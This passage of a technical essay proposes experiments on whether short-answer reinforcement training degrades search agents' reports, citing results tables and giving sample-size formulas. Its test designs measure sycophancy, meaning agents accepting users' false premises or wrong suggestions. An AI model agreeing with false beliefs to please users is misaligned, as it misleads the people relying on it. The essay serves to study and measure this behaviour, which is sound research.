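Suppose the agent's report scores 0.6 and the reference scores 0.7. The comparison score is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.7) ≈ 0.46, so the report receives half the full rubric reward. A report that scores at least as high as the reference receives the full reward, and one with a comparison score below 0.425 receives nothing. The final reward also depends on whether the cited pages support the claims.

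Xie and colleagues adopted this method after two other scoring methods failed. When the judge scored each report alone, about half the scores were close to the maximum. When the score depended only on whether the agent's report beat the reference, the agent nearly always lost. In both cases, most attempts at a question would score about the same, so the agent would learn little. A badly designed rubric reward could therefore make open-ended training look useless in a comparison with short-answer training.

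### A controlled comparison without search

None of these studies changes only the questions and the reward while keeping the model, the algorithm and the amount of training fixed. *Where and What to Reward?* does this, but for models that reply without searching. In its main experiments, every run starts from Qwen3-4B-Base and trains on 5,000 questions with the same PPO settings. The reward comes from either an automatic correctness check or a reward model trained on human preferences.

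AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard measure how often a judge model picks the trained model's reply over another model's. The AlpacaEval figure is adjusted for reply length. MATH500 is a set of math problems.

| Training questions | Reward | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | None | 4.3 | 26.5 | 71.6 |
| Mathematics | Correctness check | 29.9 | 64.2 | 79.8 |
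| Mathematics | Reward model | 34.3 | 65.8 | 78.8 |
| Several subjects | Correctness check | 35.1 | 65.9 | 77.6 |
| Several subjects | Reward model | 47.8 | 73.7 | 78.6 |
| Half mathematics, half chat | Check for mathematics, reward model for chat | 46.5 | 76.3 | 81.0 |
| Half mathematics, half chat | Reward model | 54.0 | 76.6 | 78.6 |
| Chat | Reward model | 61.2 | 79.4 | 79.2 |

Training on mathematics with a correctness check left the model 31.3 points behind chat training on AlpacaEval, but 25.6 points above its starting score. Training on several subjects with a correctness check left it 26.1 points behind chat training and 30.8 points above its starting score. Both results show a large shortfall against chat training but no sign of distortion.

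The starting model could hardly have shown distortion on AlpacaEval, however, because it had no training as an assistant and its score of 4.3 could barely fall. Almost any training that taught it to answer a question clearly would have raised that score. Developers often start search training from a model that already behaves like an assistant, whose score could fall further.

The middle rows show that the shortfall comes partly from the reward and partly from the questions. Replacing the correctness check with the reward model added only 4.4 points on AlpacaEval when the training questions were mathematics, and 12.7 when they came from several subjects. The rest of the gain came from changing the questions to chat. A better reward seems to help much only when the questions leave room for better and worse answers. By analogy, a developer who keeps training a search agent on trivia but grades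 it with a sophisticated judge model might see little improvement in its reports.

Training on more checkable questions didn't close the gap either. General-Reasoner, a similar model trained with a correctness check on 46 times as many questions, scored 30.3 on AlpacaEval. Making half the training questions chat worked better. The model trained on this mix with separate rewards for the two halves closed about half of the gap and scored highest on MATH500.

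Imitation again did more damage than reinforcement learning. After the original model learned to imitate 5,000 chat conversations, its Arena-Hard score fell from 26.5 to 12.6 and its MATH500 score from 71.6 to 46.2. Every reinforcement learning run raised both scores. Imitation isn't harmful in general, since good examples greatly improved DR Tulu. But if a search agent has been through both stages and its reports get worse, there is as much reason to suspect the example runs it imitated as the reward.

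These results are limited evidence about search, partly because the models had no search tool. The benchmarks also measure which reply a judge model rates higher, and that can be a fluent, well-organised reply that leaves out half of the minimum-wage debate. Training with a reward model that gives higher scores to agreement could even make a model more likely to accept a false premise while raising its AlpacaEval score.

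### Why transfer looks uneven

Training on open-ended tasks often improves short answers too. In *Where and What to Reward?*, the model trained only on chat came within a point of the mathematics-trained one on MATH500, although it trailed by 2.6 points on harder competition problems. DR Tulu and RubricEM show a similar effect with search. Both went through reinforcement learning on long-form questions alone, and both then gave better short answers:

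| Short-answer benchmark | DR Tulu, before → after | RubricEM, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 75.5 → 75.9 | 92.1 → 92.3 |
| 2Wiki | 66.5 → 68.9 | 77.5 → 78.8 |
| WebWalkerQA | 31.9 → 39.0 | 64.7 → 70.0 |
| DeepSearchQA | 5.3 → 8.3 (Li and colleagues' test) | 37.0 → 53.0 |
| Average | 58.0 → 61.3 (first three only) | 67.8 → 73.5 |

DR Tulu gained 3.3 points on average and RubricEM 5.7. The gains on SimpleQA, which asks for single facts, were negligible, while RubricEM gained 16 points on DeepSearchQA, which asks for complete lists. This suggests that long-form training helps most on short-answer tests that also need a thorough search. But in Li and colleagues' own test of DR Tulu, after 1,900 steps of reinforcement learning, it gained more on SimpleQA (4.6 points) than on DeepSearchQA (3.0).

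The overall improvement probably arises because an agent must find many separate facts to write a good report on a topic such as the minimum wage, so it practises most of what a short-answer question demands. An agent that trains on short-answer questions may become good at finding each fact, but it gets no practice in choosing which facts a report needs or in weighing them against each other. The smallest QUEST model, with 2 billion parameters, shows that an agent can learn the first skill without the others. After imitation training, it did well on GAIA and *Humanity's Last Exam* but lagged far behind the larger models on both report benchmarks.

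But long-form training doesn't transfer to every objective task. When Xie and colleagues tested DR Tulu on Mind2Web 2, it completed only 1.6% of the tasks, about two of 120. They concluded that it was good at reports but not at objective tasks. Without a score for untrained Qwen3-8B on the same test, we can't tell whether training lowered performance or just failed to improve it. Reinforcement learning also slightly lowered QUEST-35B's scores on GAIA and *Humanity's Last Exam*. Xie and colleagues suspect that training for readable reports weakened its general reasoning.

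The results for DR Tulu and RubricEM also make long-form training look better than it is, because both agents had already imitated short-answer runs, and reinforcement learning only had to preserve and improve an existing skill. Search-R1 had no comparable training on reports before its short-answer training. A fair test of the opposite direction would be to train the imitation-trained DR Tulu, which can already write both reports and short answers, with reinforcement learning on short answers alone and check whether its reports get worse. Neither Shao and colleagues nor Li and colleagues report such a run.

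## An experiment that could settle the question

*KARL* comes closest to the missing comparison. Its developers at the software company Databricks trained one copy of GLM 4.5 Air on short-answer questions, another on requests for biomedical reports, and a third on both. They graded each report by how many of the expected facts it contained.

| Test | Before training | Trained on short answers | Trained on reports | Trained on both |
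|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus (one fact) | 44.7 | 59.6 | 42.2 | 58.5 |
| FinanceBench (one figure from a company's accounts) | 72.7 | 77.0 | 68.3 | 76.0 |
| TREC-Biogen (a biomedical report) | 66.0 | 68.0 | 85.0 | 80.2 |
| QAMPARI (a complete list) | 45.9 | 44.1 | 50.8 | 47.8 |
| FreshStack (steps for solving a software problem) | 52.9 | 51.6 | 56.7 | 55.2 |
| PMBench (facts from internal company notes) | 33.4 | 32.4 | 37.5 | 35.7 |

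On biomedical reports, the model trained on short answers scored 17 points below the one trained on reports but 2 points above the original model, so short-answer training fell short there without causing distortion. On the other three tests that need several facts, the model trained on short answers scored 1.0 to 1.8 points below the original. These drops could be mild distortion or chance, since PMBench has only 57 questions and FreshStack 203. Training on reports, by contrast, raised scores on all four tests that need several facts and lowered them on both tests that need just one.

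The developers weren't trying to isolate the effect of short answers, and they didn't match the amounts of training. The report-trained copy went through three rounds, and the developers modelled its practice questions on examples from the report test, removing near-duplicates. That test has only 65 questions. None of the six tests covers contested questions or false premises, where the suspected habits should do the most harm.

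### Six versions of one model

A decisive experiment would make six versions of one checkpoint (a saved copy of a model) and give them all the same tests.

| Version | Training questions | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | None |
| Easy short answers | Need one or two searches | Correct answer |
| Hard short answers | Need many searches and allow few shortcuts | Correct answer |
| False premises added | The easy set, with one question in ten replaced by one with a false premise | Correct answer or correction |
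| Open-ended | Research, contested and premise-laden requests | Rubric |
| Mixture | Half short-answer, half open-ended | The matching reward for each half |

Comparing the easy and hard versions would test the prediction that hard questions teach an agent to persist. Comparing the easy version with the one with added false premises would show whether choosing different questions can prevent harm while the answers stay short.

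The starting checkpoint must already write decent reports, or training will have little to damage. In *Where and What to Reward?*, training on mathematics with a correctness check raised an untrained model's AlpacaEval score but lowered a chat-trained model's from 61.2 to 52.2. The chat-trained model's Arena-Hard score barely changed. The imitation-trained DR Tulu of Shao and colleagues would be a good checkpoint.

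The short-answer and open-ended training questions should cover the same topics, so that differences in subject matter can't explain the results. On minimum wages, for example, the short-answer question could be "In what year did the United States first set a federal minimum wage?" (1938), and the open-ended one could be "How do minimum wages affect employment?"

Each version also needs the same number of training updates. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares Search-R1, which was trained on 90,000 reinforcement learning examples, with agents trained on 1,000 to 3,000. Those agents did better, but they also used a different reward and starting model, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered.

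Versions trained for the same number of updates may still get different amounts of training. In *KARL*, runs on short-answer questions were about ten times as long as runs on reports, so one update could cover much more searching. An exact-match reward also gives no training signal when every attempt at a question fails. This was a problem in *What Training Data Teaches RL Memory Agents* (2026), where only small groups of attempts fit on one graphics processor. Researchers should therefore save each version at several points during training, record how many groups had mixed scores, and also compare versions that have processed the same amount of text.

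All versions need the same search tools and limits in both training and testing. When Xie and colleagues tested QUEST after imitation training, its BrowseComp-Plus score fell because it kept calling tools that the test didn't allow. A drop like that could be mistaken for a loss of research skill.

A fixed collection of documents is better than the live web, where results change from day to day. QUEST saved search results for reuse, but it also returned saved results for queries that were only similar in meaning. That saves money but would hide some of the differences in wording that this experiment is meant to detect.

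Finally, researchers should repeat each kind of training with several random seeds, which change the order of the questions and the random choices in the model's attempts. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, exact match was the worst of three rewards with every seed. The order of the other two varied by seed, so a single run of each could have given the wrong ranking.

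### Test questions that differ in one way

Every version should answer factoid questions, research questions, contested questions and questions with built-in premises, all on the same topics and none of them used in training. Each type needs its own score because an overall score can hide differences between versions. In the study of memory agents, which varied only the training questions, differences on individual question types were several times larger than differences in overall scores.

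For questions that assume a fact, the cleanest pair uses the same question with two versions of an invented archive. Suppose the question is why the singer Ona Brell left her band. In one archive she left after a quarrel, and in the other she died while still a member. The pair then differs only in whether the question's premise is true.

The score for a set of pairs is

discrimination = (share of false premises corrected) − (share of true premises rejected).

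Suppose the original model corrects 60% of the false premises and rejects 20% of the true ones, and a trained version corrects 45% and rejects 5%. Both score 40 points, the difference between the two percentages. The trained version accepts more of what users assume, but it is no worse at telling true premises from false ones. An agent that rejected every premise would score zero. Researchers should report both percentages as well as the difference.

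Invented archives are simpler than the web, so the test should also include real questions. An agent that does well only on the invented archives may have trouble with long pages or unreliable sources.

### What to record during a search

Exact repeats are the easiest sign of poor query variety to count. *Beyond Outcome Reward* (2025) found that runs with faults such as duplicate queries retrieved less of the needed evidence and produced fewer correct answers. But an agent can send ten different queries and still search only for job losses. For contested questions, a judge should therefore also label the positions each query could turn up, and researchers should count how many positions the whole set covers.

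Before training begins, experts should list the main positions on each contested question and mark the documents that support them. Researchers can then calculate what share of the positions appeared in the agent's search results, what share appeared in the pages it opened, and what share it reported.

The source count should include only original evidence, because four news stories about one study add no evidence beyond the study itself. Yang and colleagues built document collections with paraphrased copies of either a true or a false claim. The same method would show whether short-answer training makes an agent more likely to treat repetition as confirmation.

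For counter-evidence, *DRNOISE* (2026) distinguishes between the documents available in a collection and the refutations an agent finds and uses before it stops. It also compares each search with and without an added false claim. Its method can also help judge the stopping point by working out which answers are still consistent with the true facts the agent has seen. If an archive suggests five possible authors and the agent stops after reading enough to rule out three, two answers are still open. For a contested question, researchers could count the listed positions that the agent hasn't yet seen.

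The number of searches is a poor substitute for these measures, because a large drop in searching can be an improvement. *KARL* examines BrowseComp-Plus questions for which its models had retrieved every necessary document. In runs that ended in a wrong answer, the original model made an average of 134 further searches after it had all the documents, and the model trained on both kinds of task made about 57.

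To test premise correction, researchers should record when the agent first has enough evidence to see that the question is flawed and what it does next. In *HopRefusalBench*, Xie and colleagues describe an agent that should have stopped at a confused question but went on for another 15,248 tokens and connected Isaac Newton to the singer Olivia Newton-John.

### Keeping length and format out of the scores

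A version trained on short answers may search well and then reply in three words. That is a problem for a user who wants a report, but it differs from searching poorly. Researchers should score two reports for every run to tell these problems apart.

The agent writes one report and is instructed to use 400 to 600 words. A separate model, the same for every version of the agent, writes the other report from the pages the agent opened. If the agent's own reports get worse but the separate model's don't, training has damaged the agent's writing but not its searching.

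Before grading, another model should break each report into a plain list of claims, so that headings and polished prose can't affect the score. Graders should score citations separately and check each claim against the sources. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) offers a way to predict whether a correctness reward will teach a model to make claims it can't support. Its experiments covered a synthetic task, code and school mathematics, so this experiment could also test the prediction on open-ended tasks.

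The graders shouldn't include the judge model that supplied the training reward, since the open-ended version may have learned that judge's preferences. It would also help to use two judge models and have people grade a sample of the answers, because the size of a gap can depend heavily on the judge. In *Where and What to Reward?*, the chat-trained model led the mathematics-trained one on AlpacaEval by 31.3 points with one judge model and 13.0 with another.

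The judge used in training also needs checking. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) measures sycophancy as the rate at which a model agrees with a false belief implied by the prompt. Researchers could give the judge pairs of reports, one that agrees with a false belief and one that corrects it. If the judge scores the agreeing reports higher, any rise in sycophancy in the open-ended version may come from that judge rather than from open-ended training in general.

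### Measuring the harm done by a wrong suggestion

To find out whether training makes an agent more suggestible, researchers can give each version the wrong-suggestion test of Xiao and Yu and calculate

harm = (accuracy without the suggestion) − (accuracy with it)

added harm = (harm after training) − (harm before training).

Here is an invented example:

| Version | Accuracy without suggestion | Accuracy with wrong suggestion | Harm |
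|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 60% | 10 points |
| After short-answer training | 72% | 50% | 22 points |
| After rubric training | 71% | 62% | 9 points |

Short-answer training adds 12 points of harm (22 − 10), even though it raises accuracy on questions without a suggestion. Rubric training reduces harm by 1 point (10 − 9). The distortion is therefore 12 points, and the shortfall is 13 (22 − 9).

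Subtracting the original model's harm also removes the effect of any sycophancy that earlier preference training had produced.

The test should also include correct suggestions, to show whether short-answer training makes the agent generally rely more on users. Contested questions have no single correct answer, so researchers can measure the share of opposing positions that an answer includes instead of its accuracy.

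### How many questions and training runs

Suppose one version gets 55% of a set of questions right and another gets 45%. If the versions answer separate sets of questions, the number that each needs is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. With *p*₁ = 0.55 and *p*₂ = 0.45, the result is 7.84 × 0.495 / 0.01 ≈ 390 questions per version.

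Measuring added harm takes more questions because it combines four percentages instead of two. Detecting the 12 points in the invented example would take about 490 questions for each percentage if each used a separate set of questions. Giving every version the same questions should reduce that number, because some questions are hard for all versions and that shared difficulty cancels out when the versions are compared.

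Ruling out a small distortion takes more questions than detecting a large one. If two versions are equally good and both score near 50%, a one-sided test with separate question sets requires about 1,200 questions per version to rule out a loss of more than five points. *KARL* has only 65 report questions, which is far too few.

However, adding test questions can't make up for too few training runs. Suppose scores from repeated runs of the same training have a standard deviation of four points. With three runs of each kind of training, the difference between the two average scores has a standard error of 4 × √(2/3) ≈ 3.3 points, even with unlimited test questions. A true difference of five points could easily go undetected.

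Five kinds of training with three runs each means 15 training runs. Comparing each kind with the original on four kinds of question gives 20 comparisons. If training had no effect, on average one of these would still look significant by chance. Researchers should therefore choose the main comparisons in advance and correct for the number of tests.

### Does the habit cause the bad answer?

If the short-answer version stops earlier than the original and writes worse reports on contested questions, the early stopping may not be why the reports are worse. Training could also have changed how the agent reads or writes.

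Researchers can make the agent continue searching, as Roh and Han did with HALT, until its results include every listed position or it reaches the search limit. They should compare these runs with runs that get the same number of extra searches, but only on positions already covered. If reports improve only when the missing positions turn up, the early stopping was part of the cause. Researchers should also run the test on the original model, because if continuing helps it just as much, training didn't create the problem.

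To test the effect of queries, researchers can have the original model search while the trained version reads the results and writes the answer, then swap the roles. If answers are poor whenever the trained version searches, no matter which model writes them, its queries are the cause.

*KARL*'s developers made a similar swap with their short-answer model. Their agents summarise their own notes when a search gets too long, so one model can search while another summarises:

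| Model that searches | Original model summarises | Trained model summarises |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 44% | 54% |
| Trained | 46% | 57% |

On BrowseComp-Plus, using the trained model to write summaries raised accuracy by 10 or 11 points, while using it to search added only 2 or 3. Most of the gain came from deciding what to keep in the summaries, which counting queries would not have shown. A loss on open-ended questions might likewise come from summaries that keep facts supporting the current candidate answer and drop the rest.

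### Which results would support which conclusion

To claim distortion, researchers would need the confidence interval for the change in score to be entirely below zero. To claim that any distortion is too small to matter, they would need the interval to be entirely above a limit chosen in advance, such as −5 points. An estimated change of −3 points with an interval from −7 to +1 would leave the question open.

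The table applies to research, contested and premise-laden questions separately, since training could help with one kind and harm another.

| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| The easy and hard versions get worse than the original, but the open-ended version doesn't | Short-answer training causes distortion |
| The easy version gets worse, but the hard one doesn't | Easy questions cause the distortion, and the short format alone doesn't |
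| The easy version gets worse, but the one with false premises added doesn't | The choice of questions causes the distortion, and developers can fix it without giving up short answers |
| The short-answer and open-ended versions all get worse | Something common to all the training, such as its narrow topics, is a likely cause |
| The short-answer versions don't get worse, but the open-ended version does clearly better than they do | Shortfall only |
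| The short-answer versions don't get worse and do about as well as the open-ended one | Neither |

The version trained on the mixture matters mainly to developers. If the short-answer versions get worse and this one doesn't, adding open-ended tasks prevents the damage. That seems achievable, because *KARL*'s mixed training kept most of the gains on both of its training tasks.

### What outsiders can learn about commercial assistants

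Outsiders can measure how a commercial model behaves without knowing how its developer trained it. Xiao and Yu, for example, used closed models through Amazon's Bedrock service and supplied their own search tool, which gave them a full record of each search. But their results apply to the models in that set-up, and a company's own product may use a different search engine, instructions and search limits.

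Testing the product itself is more realistic but reveals less, because outsiders may not see every query the assistant ran or every page it read. The company can also change the model or the search engine during a study, so researchers should alternate the test conditions instead of finishing one before starting another.

Missing answers can also distort the comparison. If an assistant answers all 200 questions when they include no suggestion, but only 180 when they include a wrong one, its true accuracy with the wrong suggestion is uncertain by up to 10 percentage points, which is as large as the harm before training in the invented example.

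Even perfect records would show only the finished assistant. Outsiders can compare an old version with a new one, but the developer will probably have changed much more than the search training between releases. Finding that the new version accepts more false premises would be useful to its users but wouldn't identify the cause.

To show whether search training causes the distortion, a developer would have to publish test results from just before and just after that stage, using the same tools and instructions. It would also have to disclose what share of the training tasks had short answers, how many had false premises, how the reward worked, and which example runs the model imitated beforehand. If the developer doesn't want to release the two checkpoints, it could let independent researchers run the tests on its computers and publish the scores. These results would measure the effect of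 the whole training stage. To isolate the effect of the short-answer questions, the developer would have to repeat the stage without them.
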